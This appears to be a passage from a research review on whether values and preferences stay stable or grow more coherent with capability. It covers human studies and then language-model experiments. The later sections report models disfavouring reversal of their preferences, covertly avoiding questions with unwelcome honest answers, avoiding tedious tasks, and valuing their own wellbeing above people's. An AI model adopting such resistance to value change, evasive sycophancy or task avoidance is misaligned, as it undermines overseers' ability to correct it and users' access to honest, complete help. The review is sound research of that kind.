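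Researchers often measure the stability of values with a correlation between earlier and later ratings. It is 1 if people ranked by how much they care about power, for example, stay in the same order, and 0 if the first ratings don't help predict the later ones. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* covers three years of adolescence. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, questioned 270 people in their twenties three times over eight years. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for twelve years.

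| Group | Time between ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56, depending on the value |
| People in their twenties | 4 years | 0.69, then 0.77 |
| Dutch sample, youngest generation | 12 years | 0.34 |
| Dutch sample, Baby-boomers | 12 years | 0.47 |
| Dutch sample, everyone | 12 years | 0.44 |

The studies used different questionnaires, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Within the Dutch sample, though, the youngest generation clearly changed most.

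Much of the change implied by a correlation of 0.44 is probably noise. The Dutch correlation was down to 0.53 after one year, and it fell only another 0.09 over the next eleven. People are unlikely to change their values that much in a year and then almost stop. If the noise was the same in every survey and values changed at a steady rate, people's actual values would correlate at about 0.8 over the twelve years. That estimate is the author's own.

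People also differ widely around the average. Leijen and colleagues compared each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 and 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, but it was below 0.47 for a quarter of people, and at least one person almost reversed the order. Schuster and colleagues (2019), in *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, reviewed 25 adult samples and likewise found moderate to high stability, even through potentially life-changing events. The changes they found were small and rarely matched what theories had predicted.

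In four long-term studies, Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The structure of intraindividual value change*, found that when one value became more important to people, there were slight rises in compatible values and falls in conflicting ones. For example, someone who comes to care more about independence will tend to care less about conformity. This is the closest human parallel to an amplified preference crowding out its rivals, but the studies measured how important people said their values were, not how much of their time each value took up.

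### Ageing, generations and education

Comparing old people with young ones is a poor way to find out what ageing does, because it can get even the direction of change wrong. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) surveyed 3,962 New Zealanders over three years. According to Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, older people in that survey rated self-transcendence and conservation higher than younger people did, but individuals' own ratings of both fell during the three years.

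Longer studies suggest that adults in some countries become somewhat more concerned with others. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, analysed a survey of 7,833 West Germans that ran from 1990, when they were about 21 on average, to 2016, when they were about 45. Only some took part throughout. Self-transcendence and conservation rose, while self-enhancement and openness to change fell. This slightly supports the hopeful view of growth. But the survey measured conservation by how important people considered a happy partnership and having children, which we would expect to rise between 21 and 45.

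The same survey helps to separate education from age. The researchers compared people who gained a higher qualification at any point in the study with those who never did. The first group already rated self-transcendence 0.15 points higher on a four-point scale at 21, when many of them can't yet have finished their studies, and the gap was the same at 45. Education therefore seems to have added little to a difference that was mostly there beforehand. The evidence on other values is less clear, because the paper is inconsistent about which trends differ by education.

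*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It combined 35 studies and expressed each change in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. Depending on the group of values, people changed by 0.23 to 0.32 during a period of education and by 0.28 to 0.46 when researchers simply let time pass. The studies varied so much that the averages are only a rough guide, and they don't measure whether the changes were good. Deliberate attempts to change people's values had larger effects, about 0.5 on self-transcendence and self-enhancement.

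### Whether incoherent values change more

Omohundro expects contradictions to push an agent towards a consistent set of preferences. The nearest test in people is *Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024), a study of 7,126 children and teenagers in seven cultures. The researchers counted a child's values as incoherent if they departed from the usual pattern, for instance if the child rated both obedience and independence very highly. The less coherent a child's values were at the start, the more they changed later, with average correlations between 0.15 and 0.40.

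That fits Omohundro's argument, but there are two other explanations. A child who ticks boxes carelessly will look incoherent the first time and changeable the second, even if her values stay the same. Children may also be adjusting to the people around them. Daniel and colleagues compared each child with Schwartz's theoretical pattern and the pattern among the other children in the sample. Departing from the other children's pattern predicted change much better (0.29 to 0.40) than departing from the theory (0.15 to 0.20). That would be surprising if logical conflict alone caused the change.

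### The end of history illusion

People may be poor judges of whether their own values have settled. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through a television show's website. Some people reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers then compared, for example, 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' reports.

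At every age, people predicted less change in themselves than people ten years older reported. The gap for values, which 2,717 people rated, was about three times as large as the gap for personality (standardised coefficients of 0.46 and 0.14). It shrank with age but remained among people over 50. In a smaller study, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others would pay only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years before.

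*The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, objected that nobody had followed the same people to check their predictions. The older group might have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this using a separate study that measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, measured change scored 0.52, remembered change 0.51 and predicted change 0.65. On average, people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. The researchers had no such check for values.

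The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a subtler problem, which the writer David Berreby reported. The researchers asked people whether they would have the same best friend and the same favourite food, music, holiday and hobby in ten years. Suppose each has an independent 30% chance of changing. The best guess for each is "the same", so a sensible person would predict no changes, even though there is an 83% chance of at least one. The problem seems to extend to the study of values. If a woman thinks she is equally likely to care more or less about success in the future, her best guess is her present rating, and the researchers would record that as a prediction of no change.

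The objection doesn't apply to another of their studies, in which 1,163 people answered only a general question about how much they had changed or would change "as a person". They too expected less change than older people reported. So the illusion is probably real, but its size for values is uncertain. A person who sincerely says her values have settled may be unable to imagine what would change them.

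### Intelligence, patience and consistency

None of these studies measured intelligence. Research that does has concentrated on patience, which psychologists usually study through delay discounting, people's tendency to value a reward less the longer they must wait for it. A common formula is

present value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

where a higher k means less patience. If k is 0.01 per day, $100 in 100 days is worth $50 now. If k is 0.005, it is worth about $67.

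Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, combined earlier studies and found that more intelligent people tend to discount delayed rewards less. The average correlation between intelligence and patience was weak, at about 0.23. If you picked two people at random, the more intelligent one would be the more patient about 57% of the time.

It is not clear why more intelligent people tend to be more patient. Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues (2008), in *Individual differences in delay discounting*, tested whether working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, was the reason. They found it explained no differences in patience beyond those intelligence already explained. More intelligent people might care more about their future selves, which would be a difference in terminal values. Or they might notice that turning down $50 today for $60 next month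 earns 20% in a month, far more than any bank would pay. In that case they are better at getting money, but may care no more about money or their future selves than anyone else does.

In *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment* (2009), the economist Stephen Burks and colleagues studied several preferences among about 1,000 trainee truck drivers in the United States. Trainees who did better on cognitive tests were more patient, more willing to take calculated risks and more consistent in their choices. In 2010, Thomas Dohmen and colleagues found similar links with patience and risk-taking among about 1,000 German adults.

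The result for risk may reflect random choices rather than preferences. In these experiments, people typically work down a list of choices between a safe payment and a gamble. Suppose a person who cares only about average winnings would take the gamble in eight rows out of ten. If she ticks boxes at random, she will take it in about five and look afraid of risk. On a list where she would gamble in only two rows, random ticking would make her look fond of risk. In 2016, Ola Andersson and colleagues showed that by changing the lists, they could make less intelligent Danes look either more cautious or more daring than intelligent ones. They concluded that intelligence was associated with making fewer random choices, and not with any particular attitude to risk.

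The evidence that more able people have more coherent preferences is therefore better than the evidence that they have different or stronger ones. In 2014, Syngjoo Choi and colleagues tested coherence directly by giving more than 1,000 Dutch adults a series of budgets to divide between two risky accounts, then checking whether one ranking could explain all of a person's choices. People with more education were more consistent and older people were less so, which is another reason not to treat ageing as a stand-in for intelligence. The more consistent people may only have made fewer mistakes in acting on preferences that were already coherent, so the result doesn't show that they noticed a conflict and resolved it.

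There is also little sign that intelligence by itself makes people kinder. Burks and colleagues had the truck drivers play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. One player chose first and the other responded. Drivers with higher scores distinguished more between partners who had cooperated and partners who had not, which is different from being more generous.

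Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) sorted people into groups by intelligence and had them play similar games repeatedly. The more intelligent groups came to cooperate much more when betrayal earned money immediately but cost more later. Byrnes would expect this even of players who care only about money. Groups of more agreeable people also cooperated more, but only for a while.

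### What ethics professors do

Ethics professors reflect on moral questions for a living, so comparing them with other professors is one way to study reflection among people of similar education. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel made such comparisons, mostly with Joshua Rust. *The Moral Lives of Ethicists* (2015) lists the measures used, including voting, answering students' emails, giving blood, stealing library books and joining the Nazi party in 1930s Germany. Ethicists did not behave better than the other professors on any of the main measures, and overall they did not behave worse.

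Ethicists held stricter views than other professors on some questions. In a survey of professors in five American states, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with about 38% of professors overall. Ethicists also thought that a typical professor should give 7% of income to charity, while the other professors said 5%. Ethicists and non-philosophers both reported giving about 4%.

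Schwitzgebel suggests that many people want only to be about as good as those around them. He imagines an ethicist who teaches that eating meat is wrong, then goes to the cafeteria and orders a cheeseburger. She sees no reason to give up a pleasure that everyone else is enjoying. Reflection has changed her judgment about eating meat, but in this report's terms she hasn't discarded her preference for it, because she still acts on it.

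He prefers another explanation for the overall result, which is that reflection makes some people better and others worse, and the effects cancel out. If reflection improved a third of ethicists, made another third worse by the same amount and left the rest unchanged, the group's average would be the same as if reflection had no effect on anyone. Ethicists also chose their field, so they might have behaved worse than their colleagues if they hadn't studied ethics.

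Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019 and again found that ethicists mostly behaved no better than other professors, except that they condemned eating meat more and reported eating less of it. In 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published an experiment with 1,332 students at an American university. Some students read and discussed an article on the ethics of eating meat, and the rest read and discussed one on charity. Among the students whose campus receipts the researchers could obtain, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. Because the researchers assigned the topics, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons between professors. Moral argument can therefore change what people do, although studying it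 for a career doesn't reliably make them behave well.

### Moving towards values one does not yet have

The argument for goal preservation makes it hard to see why anyone would set out to acquire a new value. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that ordinary decision theory is also hard to apply to such choices. She imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say it is wonderful, and that you can't understand what it is like until you try. But becoming vampires may have changed what they enjoy.

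Paul's real-life example is having a first child. A woman can't work out its expected utility beforehand, because she doesn't know what it will be like for her, and it may also change what she values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she now values life as a parent at 3 and life without a child at 5, but would value life as a parent at 9 once she became a mother. Her present values tell against having a child, even though she would be glad afterward that she had one. Paul suggests that she can reasonably decide instead by asking whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become.

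This explains a sudden change better than a gradual one. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who work for years towards a value they can't yet fully appreciate. Her example is a student who takes a music class because she wants to love classical music. The symphonies still bore her, so she promises herself chocolate if she stays awake. Chocolate can't be her whole reason for listening, since she could eat it without going to the concert, and love of the music can't be her reason because she doesn't love it yet. Callard calls her reason proleptic, meaning that it rests partly on something she can already grasp and partly on a value she knows she doesn't yet fully grasp.

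A defender of goal preservation could answer that the student is satisfying a second-order preference she already has, the wish to love music. Bostrom would say much the same of the woman who decides to have a child. That answer is partly right, but the student's wish is too vague for her to know from it what success would be. She relies on teachers and people who already love music to show her when she is getting closer. She can be reasonable without having known in advance what she would come to value.

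A person can be reasonable in adopting a new value that turns out to be a bad one. A recruit to a cult may sense that its members have something he lacks, and trust them to teach him to see it. Whether he ends up better off depends largely on whom he trusts. The same would be true of an AI system that wanted to become wiser but had only a rough idea of what wisdom was.

### What carries over to AI systems

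All these studies compare people who have the same basic brain design and fairly similar abilities. A correlation of 0.23 between intelligence and patience provides almost no evidence about a system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person. None of the studies raised people's intelligence substantially and then tracked their values. They mostly compared intelligent people with less intelligent ones, who also differed in upbringing and schooling.

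People also develop among others they depend on. German adults came to care more about family and other people at an age when many of them had partners, children and colleagues who needed them, and the children in the study of incoherence seem to have moved partly towards their peers. An AI system may have learned from human writing without ever needing anyone. So the modest growth in people's concern for others gives little reason to expect the same in AI systems as they become more capable.

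Some findings about humans are enough to show what is possible for intelligent agents in general. The behavior of ethicists shows that an agent can understand and accept a moral argument without acting differently, so a system's sound moral judgments don't guarantee sound conduct. The cooperation games show that intelligent agents can behave better without caring more about others. Random choices can be mistaken for preferences in any agent, so a researcher who finds that a more capable system has different preferences should change the format of the questions to check that the less capable system wasn't just making more mistakes.

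The stability of adult values is much weaker evidence about machines, because people can change themselves only a little. An ethicist who thinks eating meat is wrong may still like the taste and have to resist it. If she could remove the taste by editing a line of code, she might do so, and her behaviour would then match her judgment. Or she might delete her doubts about meat instead, and eat it. People's values may last partly because people can't make either change.

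## Whether more capable language models have stronger and more coherent preferences

Developers release language models at many levels of ability, so researchers can give weak and strong models the same choices and compare their answers. The results seem at first to disagree, because more capable models rank outcomes more consistently while their mistakes on the hardest questions may become less consistent.

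Researchers can measure a model's stated preferences, which are what it says it would prefer, or its revealed preferences, which are what it chooses when it has to act on the choice. A man who tells a survey that he prefers opera to football, but spends every Saturday at a football match, has a stated preference for opera and a revealed preference for football.

### Ranking 500 outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) studied the stated preferences of 23 models. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two of these at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, because some models pick A regardless of what it describes. If a model did this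 for a pair, they counted the model as indifferent between the two outcomes.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value or had rarely come up. They then looked for a single list of utilities that would explain the answers. Because a model does not always answer the same way, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

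P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ turns a gap in utility into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%. Suppose a model gives a horse an average utility of 1.2 and a kayak 0.2, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the horse about 84% of the time. If one list of utilities also predicts choices that the researchers left out when fitting it, the model's preferences are fairly coherent.

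The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, which were also more decisive and had fewer cycles like the stamp collector's in their preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Choosing at random within each of the three pairs would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible results are cycles.

Some of this improvement could come from models making fewer mistakes, as in the studies of human risk-taking, where randomly ticked answers looked like a preference. A weak model may lose track of which option was A. Mazeika and colleagues tested how much the wording mattered for GPT-4o and its smaller version. The rankings stayed similar when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options or placed the question inside long software logs, so these two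 models' rankings are unlikely to be accidents of phrasing.

More capable models also came closer to valuing gambles as decision theory recommends. For example, a model that values $100 at 4 and getting nothing at 0 should value a 50% chance of $100 at 2. Other tests used 20 small scenarios in which one situation makes a good result more likely than another does. Working hard, for instance, might make a promotion more likely. More capable models came closer to valuing each situation by the results it was likely to lead to. The pattern largely disappeared when the odds were reversed, so that hard work made promotion less likely. This suggests that models value some outcomes as means to others. The tests don't show whether they want the promotion for its own sake or for the salary.

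The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Their freer answers therefore often matched the preferences inferred from forced choices, but the scenarios were still hypothetical.

### Shared preferences and dislike of reversal

The fitted utilities of more capable models were also more similar to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers trained the models on much of the same text. A larger model may just learn the patterns common to that text more accurately, so the similarity may not be evidence that intelligence corrects values.

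Capable models also don't always have preferences that people would call good. From GPT-4o's choices, the researchers calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They add that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly, which means that two kinds of stated preference can conflict.

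One apparent improvement is that more capable models, with a few exceptions, gave lower ratings to outcomes in which an AI would gain power through force. This may simply be because developers gave them more safety training. Ratings of other kinds of power neither rose nor fell with capability.

The finding closest to goal preservation is that larger models rated severe reversals of their preferences lower, relative to mild ones, than smaller models did. The researchers took two outcomes that a model ranked, then described a future in which it ranked them the other way round. They measured the severity of each reversal by the gap between the model's current ratings of the two outcomes. For example, if a model rates a fall in global poverty at 3 and a kayak at 0.5, reversing that preference has a severity of 2.5. The correlation between a reversal's severity and the model's rating of that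 reversal fell as models grew.

Omohundro would expect this, but the models could also have learned the attitude from human writing. Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not indicate that current models actively resist having their values changed.

Researchers trained a small Llama model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. The training was not meant to make the model more capable. Two models' stated preferences can therefore differ because of how developers finished training them, regardless of how capable the models are.

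### Making models do what they choose

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from ten companies and required each model to start on whatever it chose. Stated preferences are an uncertain guide to behaviour. The paper cites Shen, Clark and Mitra, who found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they take, and Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to use models' preferences as an incentive to perform better and found no reliable effect.

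Their main experiment was about boredom, or at least behaviour that resembles it. Each model was given two lists of the same kind of task, one twice as long as the other, and had to pick one and complete it. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically or writing Roman numerals. Others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. For most tasks, the smallest pair of lists had 5 and 10 items, and the largest had 80 and 160. Each model made 900 choices.

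A model may pick the shorter list only because it prefers to write less. The researchers therefore compared how often it picked the shorter list for tedious tasks and for creative tasks that required about the same amount of text. They call the difference between the two rates the tedium gap. If a model chose the shorter list 80% of the time for tedious tasks and 55% for creative ones, its gap would be 25 percentage points.

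The gap grew with capability, which Wang and colleagues measured with an index that combines several tests. They ran separate analyses for models that always reason before answering and models that do not. The p-value in the table is the chance of finding a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no relationship.

| What they compared with capability | Models | Correlation | p-value |
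|---|---|---|---|
| Tedium gap, models that always reason | 9 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Tedium gap, models that do not reason | 9 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Tedium gap, leaving out Google's Gemini models | All other families | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Cycles in choices between questions | 20 | −0.67 | Below 0.01 |
| Strength of preferences between questions | 20 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Strength of preferences between work tasks | 20 | 0.55 | Below 0.01 |

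The more capable models acted on their aversion to tedium more often, which is the closest these studies came to measuring an amplified preference directly. The evidence is strongest for the models that always reason. Among the nine others, the correlation was 0.58, but the true relationship could be anything from slightly negative to very strongly positive. The trend also depends partly on which companies' models the researchers include. It was weakest without Gemini, when the rank correlation was 0.40 (p = 0.11).

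### What the tedium gap could mean

The gap can grow because models express their aversion more reliably, even if the aversion itself stays the same. Suppose two models dislike tedium equally. When they pay attention to the choice, both pick the shorter tedious list 80% of the time and the shorter creative list 50% of the time. But the weaker model ignores the lists in half of the trials and picks whichever comes first. Because the researchers randomized the order of the lists, in those trials it picks the shorter one half the time for both kinds of task. Overall, it picks the shorter list 65% of the time for tedious tasks and 50% for creative ones, so its gap is 15 points and the stronger model's is 30, even though their aversions are equally strong.

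These numbers are invented, but the problem does occur in the other experiments. When choosing between work tasks, the older model Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of about 257 to 1. Comparing the tedium gap only among models that rarely favour a position would show how much of the trend remains.

The aversion might also be instrumental, as a way to avoid mistakes. A model with a 1% chance of error on each conversion would get a list of 80 entirely right about 45% of the time, but a list of 160 only about 20% of the time. Choosing the shorter list would therefore make a list with no mistakes more likely. More capable models make fewer mistakes, so on this explanation they should have less reason to avoid long lists. But they may also be better at predicting their mistakes.

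Wang and colleagues find the aversion surprising because developers train models to be helpful, and many users want help with tedious work. A model might have picked up the attitude from human writing, which contains many complaints about boring tasks. If so, a more capable model might reproduce the attitude more faithfully, as it does other human opinions.

In experiments with people, researchers give choices real consequences by paying out money, but a model may not lose anything by doing a dull task. The company pays for the extra computing a model needs to sort 160 words. The choices in this study are still better evidence than hypothetical ones, because they determine what the model does next.

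### Unwelcome truths and other choices

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had each model choose which of two questions to answer, most of them from Quora. More capable models had stronger preferences, meaning that their choices departed further from an even split, and their preferences contained fewer cycles. This confirmed with revealed preferences what Mazeika and colleagues had found with stated preferences.

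Part of the fall in cycles may again come from models that favour an option because of its position. When the researchers left out the six most biased models, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened only from −0.67 to −0.60. For work tasks, the same step left a correlation of just −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers prefer the full results because a model that picks option A regardless of what it says is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for predicting what a model will do, but a habit of picking A makes it harder to tell whether the model's values conflict.

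All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. For example, a man might ask whether his novel, rejected by forty publishers, is any good. When choosing between such a question and a similar one with a harmless answer, the models picked the one with the unwelcome answer only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy because the model picks a different question instead of flattering the user. They report it in weak and strong models alike, but do not report that it grows with capability. The models judged which questions had unwelcome answers, and they agreed with one another only moderately.

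The models largely agreed about which kinds of question they liked, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models' rankings. For sectors of work, the typical correlation was only 0.53, and models of similar capability ranked the sectors more alike. When the models could write about anything, 84% of their essays were contemplative. When they had a computer and some free time, they chose different activities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read news about astronomy. So models that give similar answers may still act differently when they have more freedom.

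### Improving one option in small steps

Three randomly chosen outcomes are often easy to rank. A stricter test is to improve one outcome a little at a time and check that the model never likes it less. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built such a test from Mazeika's outcomes in *Incoherent Values?*. They varied the quality or severity of one feature, such as improving a generator from poor to excellent, but not the number of items.

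They made a "ladder" of seven versions of each outcome, from worst to best, and kept 100 ladders after checking that each version improved on the last. A model then compared every version with each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. If it chooses an ordinary generator over a kayak in half of the trials, it should choose a better generator at least as often. A ladder passes only if this rate never falls from one version to the next, so even a fall from 50% to 48% counts as a failure.

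Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of these sets passed. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. They could evidently tell which generator was better, but their choices between a generator and a kayak did not always reflect that judgment.

Nor did the pass rate rise steadily with size. The table shows the three sizes of GPT-5.4.

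| Model | Sets that passed, without reasoning | Sets that passed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model, scored 60% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. They also suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, might make the small model more coherent than the larger one. This would explain why Mini did better than the full-sized model, but they did not test the idea.

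The pass rate exaggerates small lapses. Each set has six steps, so if lapses were independent, a chance of about 8% at each step would lower the pass rate to 60%. Another measure in the study, how closely the choices followed a steadily rising or falling curve, averaged 0.93 out of 1, so most of the reversals must have been small.

A model can also pass the test while ignoring improvements in the outcomes. If it always chose the kayak, however good the generator became, it would pass because its rate of choosing the generator never fell. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80%, when reasoning, but its average choices barely changed as the outcomes improved. It also had the smallest share of sets with a statistically reliable trend, so some of its apparent coherence may be indifference to the improvements.

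### Whether mistakes are consistent

Coherence can also describe what a model does when it fails. A system with the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time, while a muddled one will fail differently on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these two kinds of failure by giving a model the same question many times and dividing its error into two parts:

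error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share that variance contributes over a whole set of questions:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if all its error comes from variation between attempts.

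This example uses one of the study's three ways of scoring error, and its numbers are the author's own. A question has four options, and A is correct. Each attempt scores 0 if the model chooses A. Otherwise it scores 2, with one point for missing the right option and one for choosing a wrong one.

| Model | Ten answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | A once, B nine times | 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
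| Scattered | A once, B, C and D three times each | 1.8 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 40% |
| Mostly right | A eight times, B once, C once | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 85% |

The stubborn and scattered models are wrong equally often, but only the stubborn one tends to give the same wrong answer. The third model is far better than either and varies less than the scattered one, with a variance of 0.34 against 0.72. Its error-incoherence is still the highest of the three, because it has almost no consistent error left. Error-incoherence can therefore rise without a model becoming more erratic overall.

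Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on general-knowledge questions. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer mistakes in every group. As the models grew, their remaining mistakes became less incoherent on easy questions but tended to become more incoherent on the hardest ones, where bias fell faster than variance. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Results were similar on difficult science questions. Mistakes also became more incoherent when models reasoned for longer.

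In a simpler experiment, researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, and a larger share of their remaining error came from variance. They seemed to learn the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues predict from this that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Exam questions are a limited basis for that prediction, because a model that always picks the same wrong chemical formula has a misconception rather than an unwanted goal. The researchers also warn that if developers reward the wrong thing in training, the resulting bias could come to cause most of a model's errors as its other errors disappear. A system that had perfectly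 learned a wrong goal would have low error-incoherence and could be very dangerous.

One of their examples does involve something like a preference. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, and it answered differently almost every time. Mazeika's finding that larger models disfavor having their preferences reversed is based on averages across many answers, so a model could show that tendency overall and still answer a particular question about its own future inconsistently.

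### How all four results can be true

A chess player might always prefer winning to drawing, and turn down every draw offered to her in a good position. Both her preferences and her actions are then consistent. As a beginner, she loses most of her games to the same trap. Ten years later, she rarely loses, and each loss has a different cause. Her error-incoherence has risen, even though she wants to win as much as ever.

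A model can rank outcomes consistently and choose tasks consistently, yet make inconsistent mistakes in carrying them out. Mazeika's preference cycles measure how consistent the ranking is, Wang's experiments measure choices that lead to action, and Hägele's ratio describes how inconsistent the mistakes are. None of these measures can replace the others. A developer who wants to know whether a system will pursue a bad goal needs to know what it ranks highly and whether it can act on that ranking for long enough to do harm.

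Mazeika's and Ajayi's results conflict more directly, since both measure rankings. They probably conflict partly because Ajayi's test compares options that are closer in utility. If the total variance is 1, a model chooses the better outcome about 98% of the time when the utilities differ by 2, but only about 58% of the time when they differ by 0.2. So a model could rarely form a preference cycle among a kayak, a horse and an asteroid, yet often choose inconsistently between two generators of nearly the same quality.

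Averaging can also make a model's preferences look more consistent than its individual answers are. Suppose a model has a true order for three outcomes but picks the higher-ranked of any two only 70% of the time. If it answered once for each pair, its three answers would form a cycle about 21% of the time. If researchers instead took the majority of 20 independent answers for each pair, a cycle would appear about 3% of the time. The averaged ranking is a reasonable description of what the model tends to prefer, but a user who asks only once may get an answer that contradicts it.

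The studies therefore give fairly good evidence that more capable models have stronger preferences and fewer obvious contradictions. They give much less reason to expect that a larger model will be coherent in fine detail or behave reliably on the hardest tasks.

### What would show a change in terminal values

None of these studies shows that a terminal value grew or disappeared as capability increased. A model that avoids a tedious list may dislike tedium for its own sake, may expect to make mistakes, or may be imitating people who complain.

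Most of the comparisons also involve models that different companies trained in different years. In Wang's data, cycles among questions correlate with a model's release date (−0.69) about as strongly as with its capability (−0.67), so newer training methods could explain the decline in cycles as well as greater capability could. Hägele's Qwen3 comparison avoids much of this problem by using one model family, but it measured errors, not values.

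A better comparison would use several sizes of one model, all trained on the same text and fine-tuned in the same way. Each would choose between tedious and creative tasks and then do the tasks it chose. Researchers would first estimate how often each size answers at random, to avoid mistaking greater reliability for a stronger preference. They would then remove the instrumental reasons for avoiding tedium one at a time, for instance by having another program correct every mistake and letting the model see the corrections. If the larger models still avoided tedium more, an aversion to tedium for its own sake would become more plausible, though imitation of human complaints would be harder to rule out.

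Even then, models of different sizes would be separate systems, so researchers would also need to follow a single model as it became more capable. They could make two copies of it, train one on mathematics until it became much more capable, and train the other for just as long on material that taught it nothing new. If the aversion to sorting lists grew only in the first copy, that would be much better evidence that capability had amplified it. They would still have to repeat the experiment with a subject other than mathematics, in case the mathematics training itself, rather than the added capability, had increased the aversion.

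## Whether models' values hold when they reason longer or rewrite themselves

Some researchers have studied a single model as it wrote at greater length, reasoned before replying, worked through a long task, was trained further or rewrote its own instructions. Only further training changes the model's weights, so any change in the other experiments comes from text the model read or wrote during the experiment.

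### Longer answers

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the values a model expresses in short answers with those it expresses in long ones. In the short test, the model chose between two actions in an everyday dilemma. In one dilemma, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. Disclosing it expresses honesty and courage, while keeping quiet expresses privacy and independence. In the long test, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the dilemma, beginning with the values it preferred most. The researchers used each test to estimate how strongly the model favoured each of 301 values.

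The short and long estimates correlated only weakly. Values inferred from five arguments also agreed poorly with those inferred from ten or twenty. The researchers tested five models before and after alignment training, which turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. The training made them only modestly more consistent.

The two tests may measure different things. A model might begin with honesty because it is the most obvious consideration in Emma's case, and still conclude that she should keep quiet. The models were also small, and writing more arguments is not the same as thinking for longer. The result therefore suggests more strongly that small models lack a settled ranking of values than that length changes their values. The argument for goal preservation assumes a consistent ranking, so this counts slightly against applying it to such models.

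### Reasoning before replying

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) more directly tested the effect of reasoning. They gave models requests for advice and asked how much a good reply should encourage each of Schwartz's ten basic values. Each model then advised the user twice, once immediately and once after writing out four steps of reasoning. Another model judged which values each reply encouraged or discouraged.

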